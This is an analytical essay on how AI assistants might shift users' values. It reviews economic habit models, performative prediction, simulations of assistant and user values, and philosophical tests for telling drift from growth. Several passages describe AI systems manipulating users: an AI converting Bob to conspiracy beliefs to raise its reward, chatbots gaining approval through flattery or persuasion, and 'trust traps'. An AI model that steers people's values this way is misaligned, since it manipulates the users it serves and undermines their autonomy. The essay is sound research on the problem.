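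p is the share of people who have the trait, and k is the share at which conformity favours neither side. σ is the strength of the pull towards the majority, and α is the weight of conformity compared with payoffs.

For illustration, let α and k be 0.5 and σ be 1, and suppose that the assistant makes answering in person worse by 0.3, because doing so takes time from work that earns a bonus. If 90% of the office answers in person, the sum is 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.05, so the practice survives despite this disadvantage. If 70% do, the sum is −0.05 and the practice dies out. The tipping point is 80%, where the sum is zero.

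So a brief event, such as a busy month in which many people try the assistant, could change an office permanently. Bowles suggests that similar tipping may explain some rapid cultural changes when markets spread. The outside push on the employee could therefore grow as her colleagues change, even if the assistant stays the same. The push would also change if the assistant learned from her, but representing that requires a different kind of model.

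### Why averages may not fit one person

Vecchione and colleagues compared children with one another, so their estimate of b may differ from the effect that helping more than usual has on one child. The two can have opposite signs. People who run a lot tend to have a lower resting pulse than people who don't, but anyone's pulse rises during a run. Similarly, employees who answer many questions may be the ones who increasingly value helping, while an employee who has to answer more than usual may get tired of it.

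An average can also hide large differences between people. Suppose that b is 0.30 for half the people in an office and −0.10 for the other half, so that the average is 0.10, as in the example. With that average, the model gives a rise of 0.40 in the value under a lasting push of 1, but the value rises by 1.32 in the first half and falls by 0.37 in the second.

To estimate b for one employee, researchers would need to measure her values and behaviour many times, perhaps every week for a year. They would also have to re-estimate a, c and d for weekly steps.

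### Economic models in which tastes stay fixed

Economists have models of habit with much the same structure, but some of these models assume that people's underlying tastes never change. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, argue that economists should treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people. They say that when behaviour changes, economists should look for a change in prices or incomes, including hidden prices such as the time something takes.

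Stigler and Becker's main example is music. People who listen to good music often want to hear more of it, which looks like a change in taste. Stigler and Becker suggest that listening instead builds up "consumption capital", here skill at appreciating music. Each hour of listening then gives more enjoyment, so the person listens more, even though her taste for that enjoyment hasn't changed.

Past heroin use reduces this capital, so the same dose produces less euphoria. Someone who won't accept much less euphoria will take more heroin while enjoying it less.

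Stigler and Becker explain ordinary habits by the cost of making decisions. Suppose that a shopper buys one item at a time and that comparing sellers costs C. After a search she pays p, but if she stays with the same seller, the price she pays rises by a share δ with each purchase, relative to the best she could find. The number of purchases she should make before searching again is approximately:

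- r = √(2 × C ÷ (δ × p))

If a search costs $8, the item costs $4 and δ is 1%, then r = √400 = 20. She should buy from the same seller 20 times in a row, which an observer might take for loyalty.

The employee's delegating could have a similar explanation. After a year of using the assistant, she has forgotten the rules on train tickets, so a question that once took her two minutes to answer now takes ten. She answers fewer questions because each one takes longer, although she cares about her colleagues as much as before.

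### Rational addiction

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, turned this idea into a model of someone who plans ahead. How much she enjoys a good today depends on a stock of past consumption, which in its simplest form changes like this:

- next stock = (1 − δ) × stock + consumption

δ is now the share of the stock that fades in each period. The equation has the same form as the one for the employee's value, with 1 − δ in place of a and 1 in place of b. Consumption then depends on the stock, much as the employee's behaviour depends on her value. A record of behaviour alone therefore can't show whether past actions left behind a skill, a craving or a changed value.

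Becker and Murphy add foresight. Smoking today may make a cigarette more attractive tomorrow, but a smoker who plans ahead also considers the harm to her health. She becomes addicted only if the added attraction outweighs the added harm. People who care less about the future are therefore more likely to become addicted to harmful goods.

If the addictive effect is strong enough, some levels of consumption are unstable. Someone slightly above such a level moves towards heavy use, and someone slightly below it moves towards none. Becker and Murphy use this to explain why few people consistently smoke a little. A temporary event can therefore leave someone permanently addicted, as in the threshold example. They mention soldiers who took up drugs under the stress of the Vietnam War. Most stopped after they came home, but many did not.

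Data on cigarettes support part of the theory. In *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, Becker, Grossman and Murphy used annual sales in American states from 1955 to 1985 to estimate that a permanent 10% price rise reduces consumption by 4% in the short run and 7.5% in the long run.

The long-run effect is therefore about 1.9 times the short-run effect. In the two-equation model, the effect of a lasting push on behaviour grows to 1.73 times its first-quarter size, or 1.67 times when b is zero. Ordinary persistence would make a response grow over time, so such growth is little evidence that a value has changed.

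Rational addiction also implies that people will respond to prices they expect in the future. *Testing Rational Addiction*, by Dragone and Raggi, lists this among the model's main predictions. A smoker who expects cigarettes to become expensive next year would cut down now, while one who never looks ahead would not.

This test can distinguish planning from short-sighted habit, but it can't show that tastes are fixed, because someone whose tastes can change may also plan ahead. The employee, for example, might avoid the assistant because she foresees that delegating would make her care less about her colleagues.

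### Institutions that change tastes

Bowles argues that markets, firms and other institutions change people's preferences, by which he means their values and habits as well as their tastes. He describes several routes, including how institutions frame a choice, which norms they reward and how they affect what children learn. The route closest to the employee's case is the work itself, since people may apply what they learn from daily tasks to the rest of their lives.

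Bowles cites an experiment by Breer and Locke (1965), who gave people different sets of tasks and reported changes, in under four hours, in attitudes and values that seemed unrelated to the tasks. Because the changes happened so quickly, they may have been temporary.

A study by Karasek offers better evidence of carry-over. It followed Swedish workers from 1968 to 1974, when many employers were redesigning jobs. When workers' jobs became more passive or more active, their leisure and political activity changed in the same direction. The pattern was significant in eight of nine groups. Employers changed the jobs, so it is less likely that workers chose the new tasks because of their own values.

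An experiment by Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1995) tested something closer to what an assistant might do. Groups of five decided how much to contribute to a common fund. In some groups, the rules made contributing the best choice even for a selfish player. In others, players who contributed did so at their own expense. After eight rounds, everyone played seven more under the second set of rules. Among groups that could talk beforehand, players who had started under the first set contributed less in these later rounds than those who had played under the second set throughout, and said that fairness had guided them less.

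Frohlich and Oppenheimer conclude that people get no practice in ethical reasoning when the rules make it unnecessary. If an assistant answers every colleague, the employee might likewise have few occasions to choose between their needs and her own. But Frohlich and Oppenheimer's players were still in the same game, so they may only have learned a way of playing it.

Other features of markets may matter too. In *Endogenous Social Preferences*, Carpenter (2005) found experimentally that people showed less concern for others in more anonymous settings, and that market competition reduced this concern further. Bowles accepts that little of the evidence for his five effects would convince a confirmed sceptic.

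### How to tell a changed value from a habit

Bowles suggests that if an institution has changed people's preferences, and not only their incentives, the change should help to explain what they do outside that institution. Karasek's results seem to pass this test, but Stigler and Becker could reply that someone who speaks up at work may get better at it and then find political meetings easier, even if their preferences haven't changed. Researchers therefore need situations in which gaining or losing a skill makes no difference to what people do.

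| What researchers could observe after the firm withdraws the assistant | If her tastes are fixed and she has lost skill | If helping matters less to her |
|---|---|---|
| How many questions she answers in the first few weeks | Fewer than before | Fewer than before |
| How many she answers after retraining | As many as before | Fewer than before |
| Whether she sits with a colleague who has had bad news | As readily as before | Less readily |
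| How she ranks benevolence in a general questionnaire months later | The same | Lower |

The number of questions she answers right after she loses the assistant is the easiest measure to observe but the least useful, because both explanations predict the same result. Retraining is more informative, especially if the firm offers it to a random half of the former users. If those who get it go back to helping as much as before and the others don't, lost skill is the likely cause. If neither half does, a habit may be the cause, so researchers would also need to check whether she helps less in settings where she never used the assistant.

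Stigler and Becker could still explain a general decline in helping without a change in taste, for example as the loss of a stock of "sympathy capital". They accept that there is no direct proof of their assumption that tastes are stable, and ask economists to judge it by how much it explains. But if this stock affected how she acted at work, at home and among strangers, and determined what she would give up for other people, it would do everything that psychologists expect a value to do.

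## Models in which an AI learns from the person it influences

In the two-equation model, the assistant is an outside push of fixed size on what the employee does. But many assistants adjust to their users. If the employee forwards most questions, her assistant may start to suggest forwarding first. Its push then depends on her past behaviour, which its earlier pushes helped to produce.

### Mistaking influence for preference

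Systems that learn from people usually treat values as fixed and choices as evidence of them. That can work if the system only observes, but if it also affects the choices, its estimate of what the person wants will partly reflect its own influence.

Suppose that the employee would forward 40% of questions if nothing encouraged her to. The assistant adds a "forward" button, which is so convenient that it raises this by 10 percentage points. The assistant also suggests forwarding as often as it estimates she would like to, and each extra point in its estimate raises her forwarding by half a point:

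- share forwarded = 40% + 10 points + 0.5 × (assistant's estimate − 40%)

The assistant starts with the correct estimate of 40% and sees her forward 50%. It takes 50% to be her preference, makes more suggestions and sees 55%, then 57.5%. The estimate levels off at 60%, where it matches her behaviour exactly but is 20 points above what she would do on her own, although what she cares about has not changed. More records of the same kind would only make the assistant more certain of this estimate.

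The assistant could discover the mistake by making no suggestions and hiding the button on randomly chosen days. She would forward only 40% on those days. But this works only if her habits and values have stayed the same. After six months, she might forward 50% even on those days, because she has forgotten the rules on train tickets or because helping matters less to her.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, describe a larger version of this problem. Developers train language models on records of human behaviour, people act on the models' advice, and developers then train new models on records of what those people did. Developers can filter out text that an AI wrote, but no filter would remove the employee's forwarding, because she did choose it. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno present this as an argument, without new data, and accept that researchers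 don't yet know how often people let an AI's advice replace their own judgement.

Perdomo and colleagues (2020) studied the general problem in *Performative Prediction*. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. They call a predictive model "performatively stable" if it best predicts the behaviour that results from its use, so that retraining leaves it unchanged. The estimate of 60% is stable in this sense.

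They also prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if people respond weakly enough to its predictions. With the usual squared measure of error, the estimate for the employee settles if each extra point in it moves her behaviour by less than one point, and here it moves her behaviour by half a point. If it moved her behaviour by more than one point, every retraining would push the estimate further from 40% until she forwarded everything.

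Accuracy is a poor safeguard because a stable prediction can be wrong about what someone wants, and a system can reduce its errors by making people more predictable.

### An AI that follows its user and pulls back

In July 2026, three researchers at Google DeepMind published a model in which people's values do change. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, give each user an assistant with its own picture of that user's values. Both change at every step:

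- next picture = picture + λ × (values − picture)
- next values = values + α × (picture − values) + other influences

λ is the share of the gap that the picture closes at each step. α is how strongly the assistant pulls the user back towards its picture. The other influences are the person's surroundings, other people and random exploration.

Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength" because they assume that people will trust an assistant more, and be more influenced by it, if it behaves consistently with its picture of them. The name is a little misleading, because α would be small for an assistant that did exactly what its user asked but had little effect on the user's values.

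A simplified case leaves out the other influences, including any feedback from other people. Suppose that a colleague's breakdown makes helping matter more to the employee, so that her value rises from 0 to 1. The assistant's picture is still 0, and its drafts and reminders still put her invoices first. With λ at 0.10 and α at 0.05, the two move towards each other:

| Step | Employee's value | Assistant's picture |
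|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Eventually | 0.67 | 0.67 |

λ is twice α, so the picture moves two units towards her for every unit that she moves towards it. They meet two thirds of the way up, at λ ÷ (λ + α) = 0.67, and a third of her change is undone. If λ were 0.40, they would meet at 0.89. Once they have met, the assistant's picture is completely accurate, so a comparison of the two would not reveal that anything had happened.

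She loses that third permanently only because nothing else in this case supports her new value. If her surroundings also pull her towards a value of 1, at a rate of 0.05, her value falls to 0.79 after 12 steps and recovers to 0.92 after 50. It eventually returns to 1, so the assistant only delays the change.

### What the simulations found

Tomašev and colleagues simulated 1,000 users and their assistants, usually for 10,000 steps. They represented each person's values with 60 numbers, 40 for values that concern all of society and 20 for values that concern the person's own community. Another 60 numbers, the "environment", represented the values that would serve people best in current conditions. The environment drifted slowly or changed suddenly. People did better the closer their values were to it.

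When the environment drifted slowly, a stronger pull from the AI (a larger α) left people further behind the changes and worse off. After a shock, average well-being took more steps to return to 90% of its earlier level as α rose. Recovery was slowest when the pull was strong (α above 0.25) and the AI's picture of the person updated slowly (λ below 0.1).

The mathematics of one user explains the lag. If the environment moves in a constant direction at speed v and the user learns from it at rate w, the user trails it by:

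- lag = v × (α + λ) ÷ (λ × w)

With the default settings (v = 0.002, w = 0.05, and α and λ both 0.1), the lag is 0.08, twice what it would be without the assistant. The gap between the user and the assistant's picture of them is only v ÷ λ = 0.02. The probability that people use the assistant is exp(−5 × gap²), which falls as the gap grows but here is 99.8%. So people keep using an assistant that increases their lag, because it still seems to understand them. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap" and add that flattery would make the assistant's picture seem even more accurate.

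In another simulation, an extreme shock of 1.5 hit the population at step 30 of 150. People with α at 0.1 recovered quickly, while those with α at 0.5 seemed stuck, though they still used their assistants heavily. Tomašev and colleagues describe them as trapped, but that may be too strong, because they also prove that every disturbance in their basic model eventually fades. With the default λ and w, and ignoring drift and other people, about 37% of the shock would remain after 120 steps with α at 0.5, compared with 6% with α at 0.1. The simulation ended too early to show whether these people were trapped or recovering slowly.

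"Better off" also has a narrow meaning here, because the model treats whatever the environment favours as the right direction for change. If the employee's manager starts to reward only invoices, the environment moves towards achievement, and the model counts an assistant that helps her keep caring about colleagues as a hindrance. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that a pull towards people's earlier values could also protect them from harmful changes, such as weaker support for human rights.

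Their proposed remedy has the same difficulty. They lower α whenever the user's values are far from those that suit the environment. They also raise λ at the same time, because otherwise the assistant's outdated picture of the user would start pulling the user back once α recovered. In the simulation, the assistant has access to the values that suit the environment, but a real assistant would have to estimate them from indirect signs.

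### When the picture comes from behaviour

In the basic model, the AI's picture of people's values follows those values directly. A real assistant can only observe what people say and do, and it affects both. The model's assumption makes its results more optimistic in one respect, as a small change to the simplified case shows.

Suppose that the employee's value and the picture both start at 0, but the "forward" button keeps her answering 1 point below the level her values would produce. The picture follows her behaviour and soon settles about 0.67 below her value. It then pulls her value down by 0.05 × 0.67 = 0.033 at every step, or one point every 30 steps, without limit. If her surroundings also pull her value back towards 0 at a rate of 0.05, it stops falling at −1.

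At first, the button changes only her behaviour. The assistant makes a small error by inferring from this behaviour that she has a new value, and its influence then leads her to adopt that value.

Updating the assistant's picture of the person more quickly is also not a safe remedy when the assistant observes behaviour that it has altered. In that case, raising the update rate λ from 0.10 to 0.40 makes the fall faster, at 0.044 per step instead of 0.033. When the assistant observes values directly, the same increase means that it undoes less of a welcome change. Whether an assistant should update quickly therefore depends on whether it can distinguish a change in the person's values from a change in their routine.

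Tomašev and colleagues consider two other ways for an assistant to pull people towards new values. In one, the assistant's picture also moves towards fixed values that the developer has chosen. With α at 0.05, λ and the developer's pull both at 0.10, and learning at 0.05, users settle a third of the way from the values that suit their surroundings to the developer's.

In the other model, the assistant filters what people learn about the world. If it supplies half of what the employee knows about how her colleagues are doing, and its account reflects its old picture of her, its influence on her grows relative to that of her surroundings, which weakens. With α and the learning rate both at 0.05 and λ at 0.10, her lag behind a steadily changing environment rises from 30 to 70 times the environment's rate of change.

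### Which of a person's values should count

The DeepMind model has a fixed rule for how the assistant influences people. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask what influence an AI would choose if its designers trained it to satisfy people whose values it can change. In one of their examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant has to give priority to either her earlier preference or her later one.

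Their framework extends the Markov decision process, a standard model of a system that acts step by step. At each step, the system is in some state, takes an action and receives a reward, and the action affects the next state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy collects the most reward in total. Carroll and colleagues add θ, which stands for everything about a person that affects how they judge the AI's actions, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ as well as the rest of the world. The total becomes:

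- total = R_θ(step 1) + R_θ(step 2) + … + R_θ(last step)

R_θ is the reward as a person in condition θ would judge it. The formula is incomplete until someone decides which θ to use when judging each step.

In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob now rates being shown them at −100, but once converted he would rate it at +100. If each step is scored by the values Bob holds at the time, the AI's total is −100 after the first step, 0 after the second and +100 after the third. An AI that plans three or more steps ahead will therefore convert him. If only Bob's original values count, the AI will not show him the theories.

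Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives:

| Objective | Whose values judge each step | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier values, so it rewards influence even more |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can block later changes of mind and still leave the person unhappy |
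| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had by then without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that moment, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |
| Myopic reward | The person's at that moment, looking one step ahead | Can still reward influence that pays off at once |
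| Privileged reward | One set that someone has chosen as correct | Someone has to choose, and pursuing those values can lead the person away from them |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |

Carroll and colleagues argue that existing systems come close to several of these. A recommendation system that maximises clicks over a long period resembles real-time reward, because people click on what they want at the time. Chatbot developers often have people compare finished answers, then train the chatbot to produce the kind they prefer. This resembles final reward, since people judge an answer after it has affected them, and a chatbot can score well by flattering or persuading them.

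An objective that refers only to a person's initial values can still lead an AI to change them. In one example, Derek longs to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. His assistant can motivate him to become one, but he will then dislike the life. Judged by his initial values, the assistant should keep him writing poetry for as long as possible, however miserable he becomes.

Planning only one step ahead rules out slow manipulation, but it also ignores delayed harms. A system that plans this way will keep recommending clickbait, because people click on it now and lose trust only later. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason.

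ParetoUD is the paper's own proposal. The AI may act only if every version of the person that could result would judge the outcome at least as good as having no AI. Among the policies that pass this test, it chooses one where no alternative would be better for one version without being worse for another. This allows influence that all versions welcome, such as teaching someone a skill. But Bob before his conversion disagrees completely with Bob after it, so the only policy that passes is to do nothing. The same could happen with the employee if a later version of her was glad to be free of colleagues' questions and disagreed with the version who values helping.

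The mathematics doesn't determine which version should count. If the AI instead introduces Bob to exercise that he dreads at first and later loves, the numbers could be the same, but most people would call it good coaching. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either judge which influence is acceptable or settle for an AI that often does nothing.

These examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often real systems fail. They also assume that the AI can predict exactly how every action would change the person, which no system can do. Carroll and colleagues point out that this strengthens their argument, since choosing an objective is difficult even with perfect predictions. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of whose values count.

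A bigger weakness for studying value drift is that θ includes moods and beliefs as well as values. An AI changes θ whether it makes someone care more about status for ten minutes or for ten years. To apply the framework to values, researchers would have to split θ into parts that fade at different rates.

### Estimating the shift before release

An earlier paper by Carroll, Dragan, Russell and Hadfield-Menell, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), proposes a practical way to check how a recommendation system would shift people's preferences before its release. The researchers train a model on data about how people's preferences respond to recommendations, then use it to predict the shifts a new system would cause. They compare these with shifts they define as safe, and penalise the new system during training for departing from the safe ones.

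One baseline is the preferences people started with, and another is the preferences they would have after seeing random recommendations. In simulations, systems trained with the penalty produced preference shifts much closer to the safe ones than systems trained without it, whether they looked one step ahead or planned further. Ranking the systems by their estimated scores also gave the same order as ranking them by scores based on the simulated users' true preferences.

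That second result is only possible in a simulation, because nobody knows real people's true preferences. The paper suggests that predicting behaviour accurately would give some confidence in the method. This may be enough for tastes in videos, but it is weak support for claims about values. As the two-equation model showed, a program could predict the employee's behaviour quite accurately and still be wrong about which way her value had moved.

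What counts as "safe" also depends on the standard used. If the employee would have become more generous over the year without any assistant, the initial-reward objective would block that change by holding her to her January preferences.

### Small nudges that add up

In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) simulated an AI that is truthful and tries to recommend what its user values most. In these simulations, "agency" means how many options the user still has.

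In a simulation by Mitelut and colleagues, a user repeatedly chooses among four options that are equally rewarding in the long run. The value of each option to the user drifts at random. Without an AI, the user was still choosing all four about equally often after 10,000 steps. The researchers then added an AI that recommended the option it estimated to be best and slightly raised that option's value to the user. A single option came to dominate, even though each increase was 1/200 the size of the random influences.

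The AI's nudges matter because they tend to go in the same direction. 10,000 random influences of 1 point up or down typically add up to about 100 points, because most cancel out. If the AI always favours the same option, 10,000 nudges of 0.005 points add up to 50 points, even though each nudge is 200 times smaller than a random influence. Once an option is ahead, the AI is also more likely to recommend it again.

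But this result depends on nudges that never wear off. If 57% of each nudge remained from one step to the next, as in the two-equation model of the employee's value, the nudges would add up to at most 0.005 ÷ 0.43 = 0.012 points, however long they continued. The simulation therefore shows what repetition could do if its effects are permanent, and research on value drift still has to establish whether they are.

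Mitelut and colleagues also tried two remedies. An AI that never updated its first picture of the user still narrowed the user's choices, but less. A fixed limit on how far the AI could alter an option's value kept more options in use, which the researchers call a "trivial result". Neither remedy distinguishes a user who has lost options from one who has found what she likes and is happy to stick with it.

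### Drift in thinking and behaviour

Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, describe the same kind of loop in psychological terms. People ask questions that reflect what they already think, the AI adapts its answers to them, and the answers affect what they ask next. Over many conversations, people may consider fewer alternatives and feel more certain without having learned anything new.

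The paper distinguishes two results, cognitive drift and behavioural drift. Cognitive drift is a gradual change in people's beliefs, their confidence or what seems to them to need checking. Behavioural drift is a gradual change in what they do, such as how often they delegate a task or verify an answer. The employee's behaviour drifted when she stopped checking her assistant's replies, perhaps because her confidence in them had drifted first.

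Neither of these is value drift, because she could come to trust the assistant completely and still care about her colleagues as much as before. The paper also mostly traces how thinking influences behaviour, rather than how behaviour changes values. It is a framework without new data, so it can suggest what to look for but can't show how common the drift is.

Lopez-Lopez and colleagues stress that drift isn't necessarily harmful, since repeated conversations can also help people learn, but they worry about changes that people don't notice. They suggest simple routines, such as reviewing one's AI use each week, or treating repeated rewording of a question as a signal to pause or ask more broadly. These might help the employee notice that she no longer checks the AI's replies. A change in what matters to her would be harder to spot, because the questions in her chat history might not look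 any different.

### What a usable model would have to measure

All of these models contain quantities that researchers have not yet measured in people who use AI. Estimating them would take four kinds of evidence.

Researchers need to measure values and behaviour separately. The assistant should never see the values questionnaire, so that it can't adapt to the answers. Ideally, researchers would also record the assistant's picture of the person, for example from its saved notes. Without this record, they couldn't distinguish an assistant that quickly updates its picture as the person changes from one that strongly influences her to return to that picture, because in both cases the picture and the person would end up close together.

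Testing these models also requires repeated measurements. In the simplified case, the employee's value falls from 1 to 0.67. Two measurements would show the fall, but not whether the assistant caused it or her new concern for colleagues wore off. With more measurements, researchers could check whether her value falls fastest when the gap between it and the assistant's picture of it is widest, as the DeepMind model predicts. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues recommend combining short surveys during daily life with records of how people search, check and act, kept in a way that protects their privacy.

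Carroll and colleagues define an AI's influence as the difference between how a person changes and how they would have changed had the AI done nothing. Researchers can't observe the second in someone who uses the AI. They can compare randomly chosen groups instead, but people without an assistant may pick up new habits from colleagues who have one. Assigning whole offices to use an assistant or go without would reduce this problem. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno doubt that an AI-free baseline still exists, and one will become harder to find as AI use spreads.

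Even a good comparison of people with and without an assistant would measure only the assistant's total effect. To estimate α, researchers could give everyone the same assistant and randomly choose which users' notes to update each month. If outdated notes pull people back towards their earlier values, users whose notes are not updated should lose more of any recent change in their values. If the two groups change by the same amount, the pull is probably weak.

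Finally, researchers need to keep measuring after people stop using the AI, because the models differ most about what happens then:

| Explanation of a lower score for helping during use | What should happen after use stops |
|---|---|
| Temporary value shift | The score recovers within minutes or days |
| Two-equation model | The score recovers over several quarters as her old routine returns |
| λ and α model, with surroundings that support helping | The score recovers at the rate at which she learns from her surroundings |
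| λ and α model, with no other influences | The score stays where it was |
| Threshold model, in which colleagues have stopped asking her | The score stays low or keeps falling |

Researchers would also have to track the employee's behaviour during this period. If she starts answering questions again within a week but her score takes a year to recover, the change in her values has lasted longer than the routine that caused it. The firm should also decide in advance when use will end. An employee who chooses to give up her assistant may do so because helping has already begun to matter more to her, and her recovery would then look like a result of stopping.

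## Telling drift from growth

Someone who volunteers at a food bank every Saturday may come to care more about other people, while someone who scrolls through short videos every evening may come to care about little except being entertained. Either change can happen without the person intending it, and the same numbers in the two-equation model could describe both. Most people would call the first change growth and the second a loss, but they couldn't judge that from the measurements.

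In *The Nicomachean Ethics* (about 350 BCE), Aristotle argued that people become just by doing just acts, as builders learn to build by building. But he added that the same causes produce and destroy a virtue. Playing the lyre makes both good and bad players, depending on how they play, so counting their hours of practice would not tell them apart.

Drift and growth can also overlap, as they did for the timid person who came to prize independence after years of running a team. We need a standard to say which changes are welcome. Philosophers have tried judging a change by the person's own approval, how it came about, and the new values themselves.

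### Whether the person approves

Under an endorsement test, a change is acceptable if the person approves of it on reflection. The test assumes that people have more authority than anyone else over what should matter to them, and that they can step back from a value and judge it. The usual model of this comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who argued that people have desires about their own desires. For example, a smoker may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting it. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) discusses a version by Gerald Dworkin, who defines autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's preferences and to accept or try to change them.

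The difficulty is that the change helped to produce the person who now approves of it. The man with the videos may be content to care about little else. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) formalises this test of later approval. Under its version, an AI may influence someone only if her dissatisfaction with the whole course of events, judged by her preferences at the end, stays below a limit. An AI could meet that condition by improving her life or by making her easier to please.

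Kanwal and Tran mention judging a change over a period instead of at a single endpoint. That would catch someone who regretted the change in March but had got used to it by December, but not someone who never regretted it. Giving the earlier self a veto is no better, since the earlier self may be unable to see what is good about the new value. If both selves have a veto, often no change is allowed, as with Carroll and colleagues' proposal for an AI whose user changes.

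Colburn recounts a stronger objection by Marilyn Friedman, who imagines a woman whose upbringing taught her to want to obey her husband. The woman doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she wishes she didn't have such disobedient desires. According to the endorsement test, she should side with obedience and suppress her reluctance. Friedman thinks the reluctance may be the more autonomous part of her. If so, an influence can shape the preferences people use to judge their other preferences, and reflection won't undo it.

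People whose values have changed usually have more reason to approve of the change than to object to it, so their approval is weak evidence that the change was good, while their rejection is stronger evidence that it was bad. A rule that counts only the changes people regret, like the one in the Claude usage study, will miss many bad changes but should rarely include a good one.

### Preferences that shrink to fit the options

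In the fable behind the title of Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls a preference that shrinks in this way an adaptive preference. In the title chapter (reissued in 2016), he uses this idea to argue against the view that a fair society is one that satisfies people's wants. On that view, the fox loses nothing if someone keeps the grapes from him, since he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them, so his contentment hardly justifies keeping them from him.

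Something similar could happen to the employee in the accounts department. If her firm stopped colleagues from writing to her directly, she might decide that helping them had never mattered much, and she would then say in a survey that she was satisfied.

LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* links Elster's mechanism to cognitive dissonance, because wanting something unattainable hurts and giving up the want brings relief. This discomfort has a different source from the discomfort in the essay experiments. The fox has done nothing against his views, so it shouldn't matter whether he acted freely.

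Adapting to limits can also be sensible. A pianist who injures her hand may learn to love teaching, and few people would call that a loss of autonomy. Elster calls the deliberate version of this "character planning" and sees nothing wrong with it. Richard Holton, in his preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's *Sour Grapes*, compares it to Stoic and Buddhist efforts to want only what the world provides.

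It is surprisingly hard to say what separates the pianist from the fox. Colburn finds three suggestions in Elster and rejects them all:

- The fox's change is a purely causal process. But the pianist's change has causes too.
- The fox's change is unconscious. But people form most preferences unconsciously, including the desire for food or sleep, and this doesn't threaten their autonomy.
- A drive shapes the fox's preference, while a higher-order preference shapes the pianist's. But Friedman's example shows that a higher-order preference can itself be oppressive.

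Colburn's own answer is that the fox is subject to covert influence, meaning that he must be unaware of the true explanation of his preference. He has to believe that he is rejecting the grapes for their taste. The pianist, by contrast, can know exactly why she turned to teaching and still love it.

This suggests improving the endorsement test by telling the person how the change came about and seeing whether they still endorse the value. The firm could show the employee that she lost interest in helping in the months after it stopped her colleagues' messages. She might not mind, or she might realise that she misses them.

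But knowing the cause doesn't always stop it from affecting people, as the experiment with warning labels on flattering chatbots suggests. The man with the videos may also understand how the app works and still keep scrolling.

### Whether the person could steer

Process tests judge how a person's values changed, not the new values themselves. Ammann's *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)* calls a change illegitimate if something prevents the person from determining and correcting its course, or seriously impedes them. Using this test means assuming that taking part in a change matters in itself or protects people from bad changes, and that observers who disagree about values can still assess whether the person could take part. For example, a Catholic and an atheist might agree that a convert was free to leave, even if they disagree about whether he was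 right to stay.

Ammann's main example is recommendation systems. Their users take little active part in any resulting change, and the order in which a system presents options makes the change harder to notice and correct. Ammann expects AI assistants to go further. If an assistant does better when its user is easy to predict, it might narrow her tastes until she always asks for a burger and fries.

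A commenter on the post replies that most recommendation systems optimise only one step ahead, and that the clickbait they promote can make people *less* predictable later. Ammann accepts that the pressure towards predictability comes partly from the businesses that use these systems. The burger example is only a prediction, and Ammann acknowledges that some of the changes these systems cause in a population may not be changes in values.

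An assistant could also do wrong by preventing a change. The workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems must not prevent legitimate changes in people's values. An assistant that kept steering the employee back to her January priorities might prevent such a change, even without giving her any new values.

It is unclear how someone can take an active part in acquiring a value, since she would have to act for a value she doesn't have yet. Agnes Callard calls the effort to acquire such a value *aspiration*. Suppose a woman finds opera dull but suspects she is missing something, so she buys a season ticket. Her old values don't give her enough reason to sit through a long opera, and she has not yet acquired the new one. Callard says she acts on "proleptic" reasons, which rest on a partial grasp of a value she hopes to grasp fully.

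Aristotle asks how people can become just by doing just acts, when doing them seems to require being just already. He answers that someone can do a just act without doing it as a just person would, much as a pupil can write a grammatical sentence because someone else suggested it. To act as a just person does, a person must know what they are doing, choose the act for its own sake and act from a firm character. Doing just acts repeatedly produces the last two.

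If Aristotle is right, it matters *why* the employee answers her colleagues. She might answer because her manager counts the replies or because she wants her colleagues to have what they need. Her log would look the same in both cases, but she would be acting as a helpful person does only in the second.

Children are a hard case for process tests. Aristotle thinks the habits people form in childhood make all the difference, and that good lawmakers form habits in their citizens. A four-year-old whose parents make her share her toys has no say and can't change course. Unless all upbringing is illegitimate, the test needs a different rule for children, perhaps that they must be able to revise their values when they are older.

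The test also shouldn't require people to plan their changes. Elster came to think he had exaggerated how far people can choose their own character. Some states come only as by-products of doing something else. Holton gives the example of the novelist Stendhal, who wanted to be natural, which nobody can achieve by trying. Much good change in people's values probably happens this way, so it seems enough for the test that the person could have stopped or redirected the change.

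The main problem with this weaker requirement is that a change can remove the wish to correct it. The employee may be able to switch her assistant off but see no reason to, so knowing that she could stop does little to show whether she has drifted or grown.

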